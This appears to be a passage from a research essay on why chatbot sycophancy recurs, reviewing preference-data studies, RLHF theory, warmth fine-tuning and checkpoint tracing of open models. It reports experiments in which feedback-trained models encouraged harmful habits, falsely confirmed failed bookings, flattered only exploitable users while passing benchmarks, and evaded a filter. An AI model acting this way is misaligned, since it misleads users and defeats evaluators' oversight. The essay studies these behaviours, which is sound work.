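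Anthropic's experience suggests that sycophancy can persist in a company that is trying to reduce it. Anthropic had a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, years before OpenAI tested for it at launch, and still found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships. It published that finding and changed its training. According to Glavcom's *Штучний інтелект втрутився в особисте життя мільйонів*, Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in such conversations in the company's internal tests. Both models scored 9.8% on MASK, so the improvement may have been specific to relationship advice. Anthropic also competes for users, so its record isn't enough to separate the effects of commercial pressure from those of training, but it suggests that sycophancy can last without a deliberate choice.

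A company can also want people to depend on its product without wanting it to flatter them. Platformer argues that OpenAI will work to reduce emotional dependence among distressed users while trying to make everyone more dependent on ChatGPT for work, entertainment and web browsing. If so, a target such as 5% more daily users would push managers towards sycophancy mainly when a release is close to launch and the more agreeable candidate has better user-return figures, as HH did.

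## Training experiments: how rewarding approval produces sycophancy

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the choice of HH, but researchers can test a simpler version of it. They train a model with one added incentive to please people and measure whether sycophancy rises, which it usually does. How far this explains a relapse in a commercial chatbot depends on whether real people's ratings favour agreement, and whether that bias remains when a developer combines those ratings with other rewards.

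### What human ratings reward

The idea that human feedback encourages sycophancy rests largely on work at Anthropic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being picked, with the other features held constant. It predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices on pairs held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model did.

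Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply crowdworkers preferred, though it was not always the top one. The effect was small, because no single feature changed a reply's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. A reply that agreed with the user would therefore win at most about 56 of 100 otherwise even comparisons. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chances. Crowdworkers did not generally prefer flattery to truth, but they somewhat favored agreement, which matters when the agreeable reply is not the truthful one.

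Sharma and colleagues also optimised replies against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then made a "non-sycophantic" version of the model by adding to its input a conversation in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Using this version to choose the best of several replies gave more truthful answers. So the original could apparently detect many truthful replies, and the sycophancy came partly from what it had learned to score highly.

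*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) narrows the claim by separating deserved from undeserved agreement in such data. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and scored each reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. The table gives the results for three public datasets, as percentages of comparisons.

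| Dataset | Who chose | Comparisons | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | 18,060 | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing two models | 12,759 | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 32,891 | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

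When the two replies differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The results went in the same direction with two other graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a separate analysis of four preference datasets, in which Cheng and co-authors found slightly more social sycophancy in the preferred replies.

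The datasets disagree on the important cases, those where the user is wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred responses that challenged the user. High stakes widened the gap in Chatbot Arena from 7.8 to 16.3 points and narrowed it in HH-RLHF from 12.5 to 2.9. The datasets differ in both their questions and their raters, so we can't tell from this comparison which matters more.

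The approval incentive need not be constant, which changes what it can explain. Raters' lean toward sycophantic answers evidently depends on who they are, what they rate and the instructions they are given. A developer who replaces crowdworkers' comparisons with ratings from users may strengthen the incentive without intending to.

Even if most of the agreement that people reward is deserved, a reward model trained on it can learn the cruder rule that agreement is good and apply it to users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. They suggest auditing preference data by whether the user's claim is valid and rebalancing it before training.

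### When optimising a reward raises agreement

A small lean in the ratings need not stay small. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and let *p* be the share of the model's replies that endorse the false claim before this training. Each reply earns a reward *r*. In the idealised training that they analyse, the probability of each reply is multiplied by e^(β*r*), and all the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. The number β measures how hard the training pushes. It follows that:

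- exact change in *p* = Cov(*A*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*
- approximate change when β is small = β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average *r* of endorsing replies − average *r* of correcting replies)

*A* is 1 for a reply that endorses the claim and 0 for one that corrects it. *Z* is the average of e^(β*r*) over all replies. Cov, the covariance, is positive when endorsing replies have more weight on average than correcting ones. When training is gentle, whether endorsement rises or falls depends only on which kind of reply earns the higher average reward.

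Suppose a model endorses a false claim in 20% of its replies, replies that endorse the claim earn one point more than replies that correct it, and β is 1. Training doubles the rate of endorsement to about 40%. If the rate had started at 1%, it would reach only 2.7%, because there would be few endorsing replies to reinforce. The theory therefore predicts little harm on questions where the model is sure of its answer whatever the user thinks.

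The same arithmetic applies to a repaired chatbot. If the repair cuts the rate to 5%, and the next round of training starts from the repaired model but uses the old reward, the rate climbs back to 12.5%.

More training can also turn a fall in sycophancy into a rise. Suppose that correcting replies always earn 1, while nine in ten endorsing replies earn 0 and the tenth, unusually charming, earns 3. Endorsing replies do worse on average, so gentle training (β = 0.5) lowers their rate from 20% to 17%. But the rate is 21% at β = 1 and 58% at β = 2, because stronger training favours the highest-scoring replies, which endorse the claim. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen. A developer could therefore see sycophancy return after training harder with the same reward mix.

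They also trace the reward back to the raters. It depends on the average log-odds with which raters pick an endorsing reply over a correcting one, which differs from how often they pick it. If nine in ten endorsing replies beat a correction 60% of the time and the tenth, an egregious one, wins only 1% of the time, raters choose endorsement in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds are slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09), so a reward model that fits these ratings perfectly will on average score corrections higher. A count of how often people prefer agreement, like the gaps in the Meta study, is therefore only a rough guide to what training will do.

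To measure how often reward models favour sycophantic replies, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models. The supportive replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Because accurate replies scored higher on most prompts, whether sycophancy rises overall depends on whether increases on some prompts outweigh decreases on others.

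The scores predicted behaviour. The researchers sorted prompts by which kind of reply the reward model favoured, then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured endorsement and fell on the others. This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the 30–40% figure is for how often it occurs. The two sets of replies came from different instructions, so some of the difference in score may reflect style, and the reward models were small, at about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

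The remedy they derive is a penalty on endorsement, applied only where the user's claim is false. Its size is:

- λ = (1/β) × log(average e^(β*r*) of endorsing replies / average e^(β*r*) of correcting replies), or zero if that is negative

In the 20% example, a penalty of exactly one point cancels the advantage of endorsing replies and leaves the rate at 20%. Of all the corrections that stop training from increasing agreement, this one changes the trained model least. But it would not remove sycophancy the model already had, and Yao and colleagues found deference to a stated claim in every base model they tested. The penalty also needs a detector that can tell when a user is wrong and when a reply endorses the error, and training can exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, though they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman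 in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy.

### How harmless additions tip the balance

The theory treats the reward as one number, but developers build it from several signals. Suppose a user proposes a mistaken explanation and the model can give either of two answers. The accurate answer scores 0.70 on the developer's primary signal and 0.40 on user feedback, while the agreeable one scores 0.50 and 0.80. The agreeable answer gets the higher reward once user feedback has more than a third of the total weight. Now suppose the developer is considering two new signals instead of one. They measure different things, but both give the accurate answer 0.40 and the agreeable one 0.80, as user feedback does.

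| Reward mix | Accurate answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal alone | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Primary 0.8, one new signal 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Primary 0.6, both new signals 0.2 each | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Each addition passes a test on its own, but together they reverse the order of the answers. Both count as causes, because removing either would restore the accurate answer. OpenAI may have had something like this in mind when it wrote that its April 2025 changes had each looked beneficial.

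A fix can fail in the same way while it is still in place. Suppose the developer responds by adding a sycophancy score that gives the accurate answer 1 and the agreeable one 0. The primary signal has a weight of 0.5, the two feedback-like signals together have 0.4, and the new score has 0.1. The accurate answer wins again, by 0.61 to 0.57. A few months later, another team adds a signal that favors the agreeable answer as much as the feedback-like signals do, with half their combined weight, and the existing weights shrink in proportion. The agreeable answer now wins by 0.61 to 0.58 because the sycophancy score has become too small a part of the total. A developer who checked only that the score was still included would miss the problem.

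### Training on users' ratings

Ratings from users are more worrying than ratings from paid annotators, because users rate replies that might flatter them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that user ratings therefore produce more sycophantic rewards, since a user who holds a false belief will tend to favour a reply that shares it. The large gap on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies in their own conversations, is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't test it.

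Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when user ratings are the reward. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated chatbot, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of situation:

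- users who want support for a harmful habit, such as drug use
- users who ask for a booking that fails because of an error they can't see
- users who are undecided about doing something harmful for the first time
- users who ask politically loaded questions

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged the habits, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. The original model already agreed with users' politics fairly often, but it mostly lacked the other behaviours. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

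In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people who want help with a habit. The researchers therefore made only some of the users in that setting gullible. When just 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their habit, it learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice, so the average user would not notice the problem.

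Standard tests often missed the harmful behaviour too. Scores on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy benchmarks frequently did not change after training, even when all the users were exploitable, and when only 2% were, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Making ordinary safety data up to 75% of the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores. A developer who saw those improved scores could announce in good faith that sycophancy had fallen, while affected users still saw the same behaviour.

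Filtering, in which another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, worked better in some situations, though not reliably. In the booking task it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot began to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The chatbot still had an incentive to avoid a thumbs-down, so it learned a way to do so that the filter didn't catch. This resembles Steven Adler's warning that a model might learn to avoid sycophancy only when it would be obvious.

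### Training for warmth

Approval can enter training without a reward. In the *Nature* study *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models to be warmer using only examples of friendly replies, with no ratings or reinforcement learning. They had GPT-4o rewrite chatbot replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep their content. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that they used 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o itself.

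The warm models and the originals answered questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, ranging from 4.9 on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is not this average. The gap between the warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer and 12.1 when the user also added an emotional remark.

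Only part of this is sycophancy. The gap was already more than 7 points when the user expressed no opinion, so the user's false belief accounts for roughly a third of the 11 points. The rest is a general loss of accuracy, although some of the questions hint at an answer. For example, when asked whether vegetarian foods commonly contain hidden meat, the warm Llama-70B replied that many can "sneak in hidden meat ingredients".

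The researchers ran several checks on the cause:

- **General ability.** Scores on broad knowledge and mathematics tests hardly moved, except for an 8.6-point fall on the knowledge test for the smallest model.
- **Safety.** Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for this only reduced the effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
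- **Fine-tuning itself.** Three of the models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style did about as well as the originals or better, with changes in error rate from 3 points worse to 13 points better.

The cold models are the most persuasive check. They went through the same procedure with the same conversations, so extra training alone doesn't explain the damage. But the experiment doesn't establish that a friendly tone caused it. The instructions for the warm rewrites called for reassurance and "validating their feelings" as well as informal language, so the models practised validation along with friendliness. OpenAI's claim that it made GPT-5 warmer without more flattery is therefore compatible with this experiment, if OpenAI managed to separate friendliness from validation.

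Warmth instructions in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect on two of the models. When the question included a user's false belief, errors rose by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B.

The 2026 Meta study tested whether sycophancy can also arise when an AI judge scores replies against a written rubric, as developers increasingly have it do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make such a judge favour sycophantic replies, among them supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, once with rubrics that emphasised a value and once with rubrics that suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the value. Values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The effect is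 modest and the values were chosen to produce it, but it means that one well-meant word in a rubric can make a model more sycophantic, even without the bias of human raters.

In the same study, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 existing models without further training, more than twice the effect of the rubrics.

### From the laboratory to a commercial release

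These experiments show that pressure towards approval or warmth is enough to make a model more sycophantic, at least in the models and conditions tested. In Williams's and Ibrahim's work, the researchers changed one thing and found that the resulting model was more sycophantic than the one they started from. That is a stronger kind of evidence than OpenAI's description of its own update.

Showing that something can cause sycophancy doesn't show that it caused a particular regression, because other things can cause it too. User ratings, warm training examples, a persona prompt, a grading rubric and harder optimisation of an unchanged reward could each have made ChatGPT more agreeable. Outsiders don't know which of these factors were present in the GPT-6 version that OpenAI toned down in October 2026.

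Critics can fairly object that these experiments don't resemble the training of a commercial model, since much of the work used small open models and Williams's users were simulated. The objection about model size is weaker than the one about simulated users, because Ibrahim and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind a commercial Claude model. Larger models know more, and the theory predicts that this partly protects them on factual questions, because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is tiny when a model almost never endorses the error. The theory predicts much less protection on personal advice, because commercial models in the Stanford study sided with the Reddit users about half the time, and *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50%.

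The simulated users are a more serious problem, because the researchers decided in advance what those users would reward. The experiment shows what a chatbot learns from people who reward validation, but not how many people do. Evidence on that has to come from other sources. Participants in the Stanford experiments rated sycophantic replies higher, and real voters on Chatbot Arena favoured agreement on invalid moral claims. Williams and colleagues add that their argument requires only a small minority of such users, as the 2% result suggests. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and others in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators. Deploying a manipulative chatbot to real users over many rounds would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

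Commercial developers also combine user ratings with rewards for correctness, penalise sycophancy directly and test before launch, steps that these experiments mostly leave out. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated process may balance warmth and accuracy better than theirs did. Anthropic's falling rates on MASK suggest that a developer can counteract the pressure towards sycophancy with some success. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of that pressure than of its size in any product. The measured effects range from about 3 points, when a rubric emphasised one value, to a nearly complete change of behaviour, when user ratings were the whole reward. No AI company has published the reward weights that would show where its own model falls in that range.

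## Open models traced stage by stage: inherited or learned again?

Commercial developers release only the finished model, so outsiders can't tell when in training it became sycophantic. A few groups publish more, including the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its OLMo models as base models and again after each stage of post-training. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the checkpoints leading from a base model to a release form a lineage. Researchers can ask every checkpoint in a lineage the same questions and see when the answers change.

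Tracing open models stage by stage helps explain recurrence because a new version could become sycophantic in two ways. It could inherit sycophancy from its base model, in which case the developer has to suppress it again in every version built on that base. Or it could learn sycophancy again during post-training, in which case recurrence depends on what changed in that training.

Most open recipes begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training follows, often by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of replies to favor the one marked as better. Some recipes end with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, so the model gets no reward for winning approval.

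### Deference comes with the base model

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five lineages: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Tülu-3, which starts from the Llama-3.1 base. They showed the models each question from four multiple-choice sets, first alone and then with an added sentence that named one of the options. They used forty such sentences, which varied the speaker's identity, reliability and confidence.

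Every base model moved towards the option a source named, and it moved further when the source was a professor than when it was a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons of this kind and checked whether each pointed the same way in the base model and the released version. They matched in 196 of 200 cases, so released models inherit their ranking of sources from their base models.

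Released models don't necessarily inherit the strength of the effect from their base models. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which makes no claim about the answer, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In a base model, the user's own opinion raised the log-odds of the named option by only about one unit more than a bare mention did, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the released OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, it added two to four units, a factor of roughly 7 to 55. The Llama-3.1 lineage stayed close to its base model.

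Post-training also made the models much surer of their answers, increasing the chosen answer's lead over the next option by a factor of between two and twenty. The released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models, although the claims moved them at least as much in most lineages. According to Yao and colleagues, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) found something similar in six model families, where instruction tuning mainly made models surer of their answers rather than less affected by the claims. The paper compared base and tuned models in all six families but followed the training stages in only one, so the general result doesn't show which stage was responsible.

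A third team found the opposite pattern in flip rates. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave models casual hints, wrongly labelled examples and invented earlier replies. Base models generally caved much less than tuned ones, and the team concluded that alignment tuning largely creates the weakness. Some of the difference between the studies probably comes from the cues. An invented earlier reply resembles a conversation more than a sentence placed before a question does, and Yao and colleagues also found that post-training made models more compliant in conversation.

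### Capitulation to a bare objection

For the conversational test, Yao and colleagues let the model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They counted how many correct answers it dropped, again in five groups by firmness.

The Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral base models dropped at most 20% of their answers at every level of firmness, except for Qwen2.5 at its two lowest levels, and almost none at the highest. The OLMo-2 base model is excluded because it stopped replying with a letter. Released models dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Every post-trained checkpoint gave in more often than its base at every level of firmness.

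The stage at which capitulation increased depended on the training recipe. It rose at each step of OLMo-2's post-training, whereas Tülu-3 capitulated most after supervised fine-tuning and then improved under preference training. So preference training isn't always the cause.

### Thirty lineages and a different answer

Huang and Cai reached a different conclusion about base models. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them saved during pretraining. Each trial used a short moral story, such as one about a narrator who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict, "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another. The user then disagreed, expressed doubt or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They measured capitulation as how much more often the model changed its verdict after disagreement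 or doubt than after a neutral remark.

In most lineages, both deference and capitulation were present before post-training. In the OLMo-3 7B base model, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 54 percentage points. This effect had jumped from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps late in pretraining, when the developers introduced data containing instructions and replies. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first published checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points, even though the model's pretraining data also included instruction-style text.

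Post-training then raised the average in some lineages and lowered it in others. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change between base model and release was 11 points. The Instruct and Think versions of OLMo-3 7B share a base, but Instruct became less prone to capitulation and Think, which reasons before answering, became more prone to it, each by about 15 points or less.

### Why the two studies disagree about base models

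Wording accounts for much of the disagreement. Huang and Cai's main figure comes from a user who names the other verdict, while Yao and colleagues' comes from a user who names no alternative. When each team tried a message close to the other's, the results looked more alike. In OLMo-3 7B, "Are you sure?" had almost no effect beyond that of the neutral remark. When Yao and colleagues replied "I think the answer is B", the Llama-3.1 base model switched on about half of its questions, however firm its first answers had been. Mistral's base model still kept its firmest answers.

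The number of possible answers probably matters too. On a two-option question, a user who says the answer isn't right has implied the other one, while on a four-option question the same objection leaves three candidates. The main exception in Yao and colleagues' results fits this reading, because base models did give in to the bare objection on the two-option questions in one of their sets.

Question type explains some of the rest. When Huang and Cai repeated the test with 240 factual claims, the opposing opinion moved the OLMo-3 7B base model by 39 points instead of 54, and the Llama-3.1 8B base model by only 6 to 13. Yet the same Llama model switched about half the time in Yao and colleagues' study. This may be partly because Huang and Cai subtracted the changes that followed a neutral remark, while Yao and colleagues did not.

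Nobody has properly tested whether planted answers explain it. Yao and colleagues counted only the model's own correct answers. Huang and Cai planted both verdicts, so in one of the two runs the model had to defend a verdict it might never have chosen, and a change could be a correction. They checked whether released models followed the user more readily after a false planted verdict than after a true one, and for most models the difference was small. But that check covered only deference and included no base models. A proper test would give the same base model the same objections, once with its own answers and once with planted ones.

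Base models are also awkward to test in conversation because they have no fixed dialogue format. Changing the dialogue layout lowered the OLMo-3 base model's factual result from 39 points to 26. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Genadi and others in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. Neither wording nor a named alternative explains that result.

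Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used stronger pressure. After a model answered a mathematical or medical question, they challenged it with rebuttals that escalated from simple disagreement to claims of authority, reasons and citations. They also tested for agreement with a user's stated opinions and for social sycophancy, which includes validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses at each stage.

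| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
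| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

When users argued against their answers, the base models abandoned most of their correct ones, and fine-tuning made all three more resistant. Together with Yao and colleagues' results, this suggests that base models mostly keep their answers when the user only expresses doubt but often give way when the user supplies an answer or an argument, and that post-training makes them give way to doubt alone.

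### Learned again, sometimes from neutral data

The table also shows that social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points during supervised fine-tuning and barely changed afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues therefore hold the developers who choose the training data more responsible than the people who rate replies.

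That conclusion may understate the role of approval. Developers often use existing models to write the example replies for fine-tuning, and if those models learned from human ratings, the examples could pass on the raters' preferences even though this stage uses no ratings. Yang and colleagues' comparison can't detect this.

In the OLMo-3 row for rebuttals, sycophancy fell by 18 points at fine-tuning and then rose by about 7. This is a small-scale case of sycophancy falling and partly returning within one lineage, although nobody had announced a fix. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a sharper rise in the same model family. They challenged OLMo-3 7B on 1,000 factual questions it had answered correctly, using 11 different objections. The model gave in 12% of the time after fine-tuning and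 32% after preference training, and stayed near that level through the final stage.

OLMo's sycophancy came from the choice of models that wrote the replies in its preference data. For about half of the data, the developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, for every preferred reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, for every rejected reply, on the theory that a student model learns from the difference in quality. The larger model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic, and OLMo learned that difference too. The content of the examples did not look responsible. Only 4% were conversations of more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, none of which showed sycophantic agreement.

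Blank and colleagues confirmed this by intervention. When they trained on that part of the data alone, OLMo gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's replies became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. They then trained 15 versions with different pairs of teacher models and found that a simple quantity predicted the result fairly well (R² = 0.76):

- ln(sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred replies / sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the rejected replies)

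If the two teachers are equally sycophantic, the logarithm of the ratio is zero, no matter how sycophantic they are. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast between the two sets of replies caused most of it.

Tülu-3 8B provides a check on a second training recipe. Its original preference data came from a varied pool of models, and capitulation fell slightly when the developers trained on it, as Yao and colleagues also found. Capitulation more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the replies in that data with ones from the same Qwen pair.

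Cleaning the data doesn't help much. Blank and colleagues used a probe of the model's internal activity to flag sycophantic pairs, but removing up to 60,000 flagged pairs, out of roughly 260,000, had only weak effects. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a similar failure after 30,000 pairs were removed. This dataset would therefore have passed the audit for undeserved agreement that the Meta researchers recommended.

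This is one way sycophancy can return without user ratings or a commercial motive. A developer that switches to a more capable model to write its preferred replies could double capitulation without changing the reward or adding any flattering examples. This most resembles the changed-reward-mix explanation, except that the source of the data changes instead of the reward mix.

### Same base, different weak points

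A model's average can stay the same even if the stories that sway it most change. Huang and Cai therefore also recorded how much an opposing opinion moved each model on each of the 240 moral stories. They call this record an item map.

They then tried to predict a released model's map from an earlier or related model. Some stories are easy to sway in any model because their verdicts are unstable even without pressure, so the researchers first made a prediction from the source model's unpressured answers alone. Then they added the source model's own map and measured the improvement on stories that they had held back:

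- improvement = 1 − (squared error with the map / squared error without it)

A score of 1 means that the map removes all the remaining error, and 0 means that it removes none of it. For the released Tülu-3 8B, the map of its own preference-stage checkpoint scored 0.85, and the map of its fine-tuning checkpoint scored 0.44. The map of the Llama-3.1 base model scored 0.03. The map of Meta's Llama-3.1 Instruct, which starts from the same base but follows a different recipe, scored 0.19.

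Models built on the same base can differ widely. Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model both come from the Llama-3.1 8B base, but in the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3 and only from 49% to 60% in the Instruct model.

Those siblings might be unusually far apart because different companies trained them. The two OLMo-3 7B versions come from one developer, and the Instruct version starts from the Think version's fine-tuned checkpoint. Even so, each version's map scored only 0.11 to 0.14 in predicting the other's, compared with more than 0.9 for a model's own preference-stage checkpoint.

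Models can inherit weak points when post-training is lighter. Huang and Cai examined five OLMo-3 versions that skipped fine-tuning and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The base model's map of weak points scored between 0.33 and 0.94 on these versions, and lower when the researchers used the chat format. Fine-tuning and preference training seem to rewrite the map left by pretraining, which fits the finding that OLMo-3 learned new habits from its teachers.

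### What this does to a fix

A developer might collect the questions on which its chatbot gave in most, retrain it until it holds firm on them, and keep them as a regression test for later versions. Huang and Cai's results suggest how well that test would work on those versions. They listed the 48 of 240 stories (a fifth) on which the released Tülu-3 70B yielded most, then checked how many also appeared on related models' lists. The list from its own preference-stage checkpoint included 90% of them, or about 43. A sibling model's list included half, compared with the fifth expected by chance.

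If the next version follows a new route, as Tülu's siblings did, the old list would therefore miss about 24 of that version's 48 worst questions. The developer could get a clean result and announce that the fix had held while the chatbot still gave in to users on other subjects. Two consecutive releases of a commercial model probably share more training data than these siblings do, so the overlap may be greater. The overlap also depends on where the new version branches off. Most of these models' maps changed little in the last stage, so an old list should still work if the developer repeats only that stage, but not if it redoes the fine-tuning.

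This reshuffling alone could explain some reports that sycophancy has returned. If two versions of a model give in equally often but on different questions, people who ask about the subjects that got worse will notice a relapse, while those who ask about the ones that improved are less likely to complain.

The checkpoints also count against the simplest approval-incentive explanation, in which each round of training increases sycophancy. Average sycophancy fell in many lineages. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by almost 12 points during the final stage, even though that stage mainly rewards answers that a program can verify. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's more careful theory allows sycophancy to rise or fall, since endorsement of users' views falls wherever corrections earn the higher reward.

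But open recipes are a poor test of the incentive that commercial developers face. In OLMo-3's preference data, a GPT model judged some of the pairs, a fixed rule about model size decided most of the others, and users' approval played no part. The rises and falls in sycophancy show that post-training doesn't always increase it, but they leave open whether training on users' approval usually does.

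### From small models to commercial chatbots

Most of these checkpoints have 8 billion parameters or fewer, far below the likely size of a commercial model. But Yao and colleagues found similar pushes in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Huang and Cai's pattern of weak points also held at 70 billion, so size may matter less than expected.

The answer formats are a more serious limit. Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy from a one-letter answer, and Huang and Cai from a choice between two words, in exchanges of at most two user turns. A chatbot that reasons first, or that advises someone over twenty messages, may behave differently. Huang and Cai also sampled full replies at some checkpoints. These matched the one-word answers less well in some base models, where the two teams disagree most.

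Each lineage is also a single training run. Repeating the same recipe might give somewhat different results at each stage by chance, and neither team could measure how different. Except in Blank and colleagues' experiments, many ingredients changed between stages, so a rise at fine-tuning can be traced to that stage but not to a particular ingredient.

The largest gap is that none of these teams traced flattery, which users complained about in April 2025 and again in October 2026, from one training stage to the next. Yang and colleagues' social test comes closest. Its scores jump at fine-tuning, which suggests that models pick up a validating manner from example replies. However, the test doesn't score compliments, and the base models' scores cover only their coherent responses.

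## Tests that would tell the explanations apart

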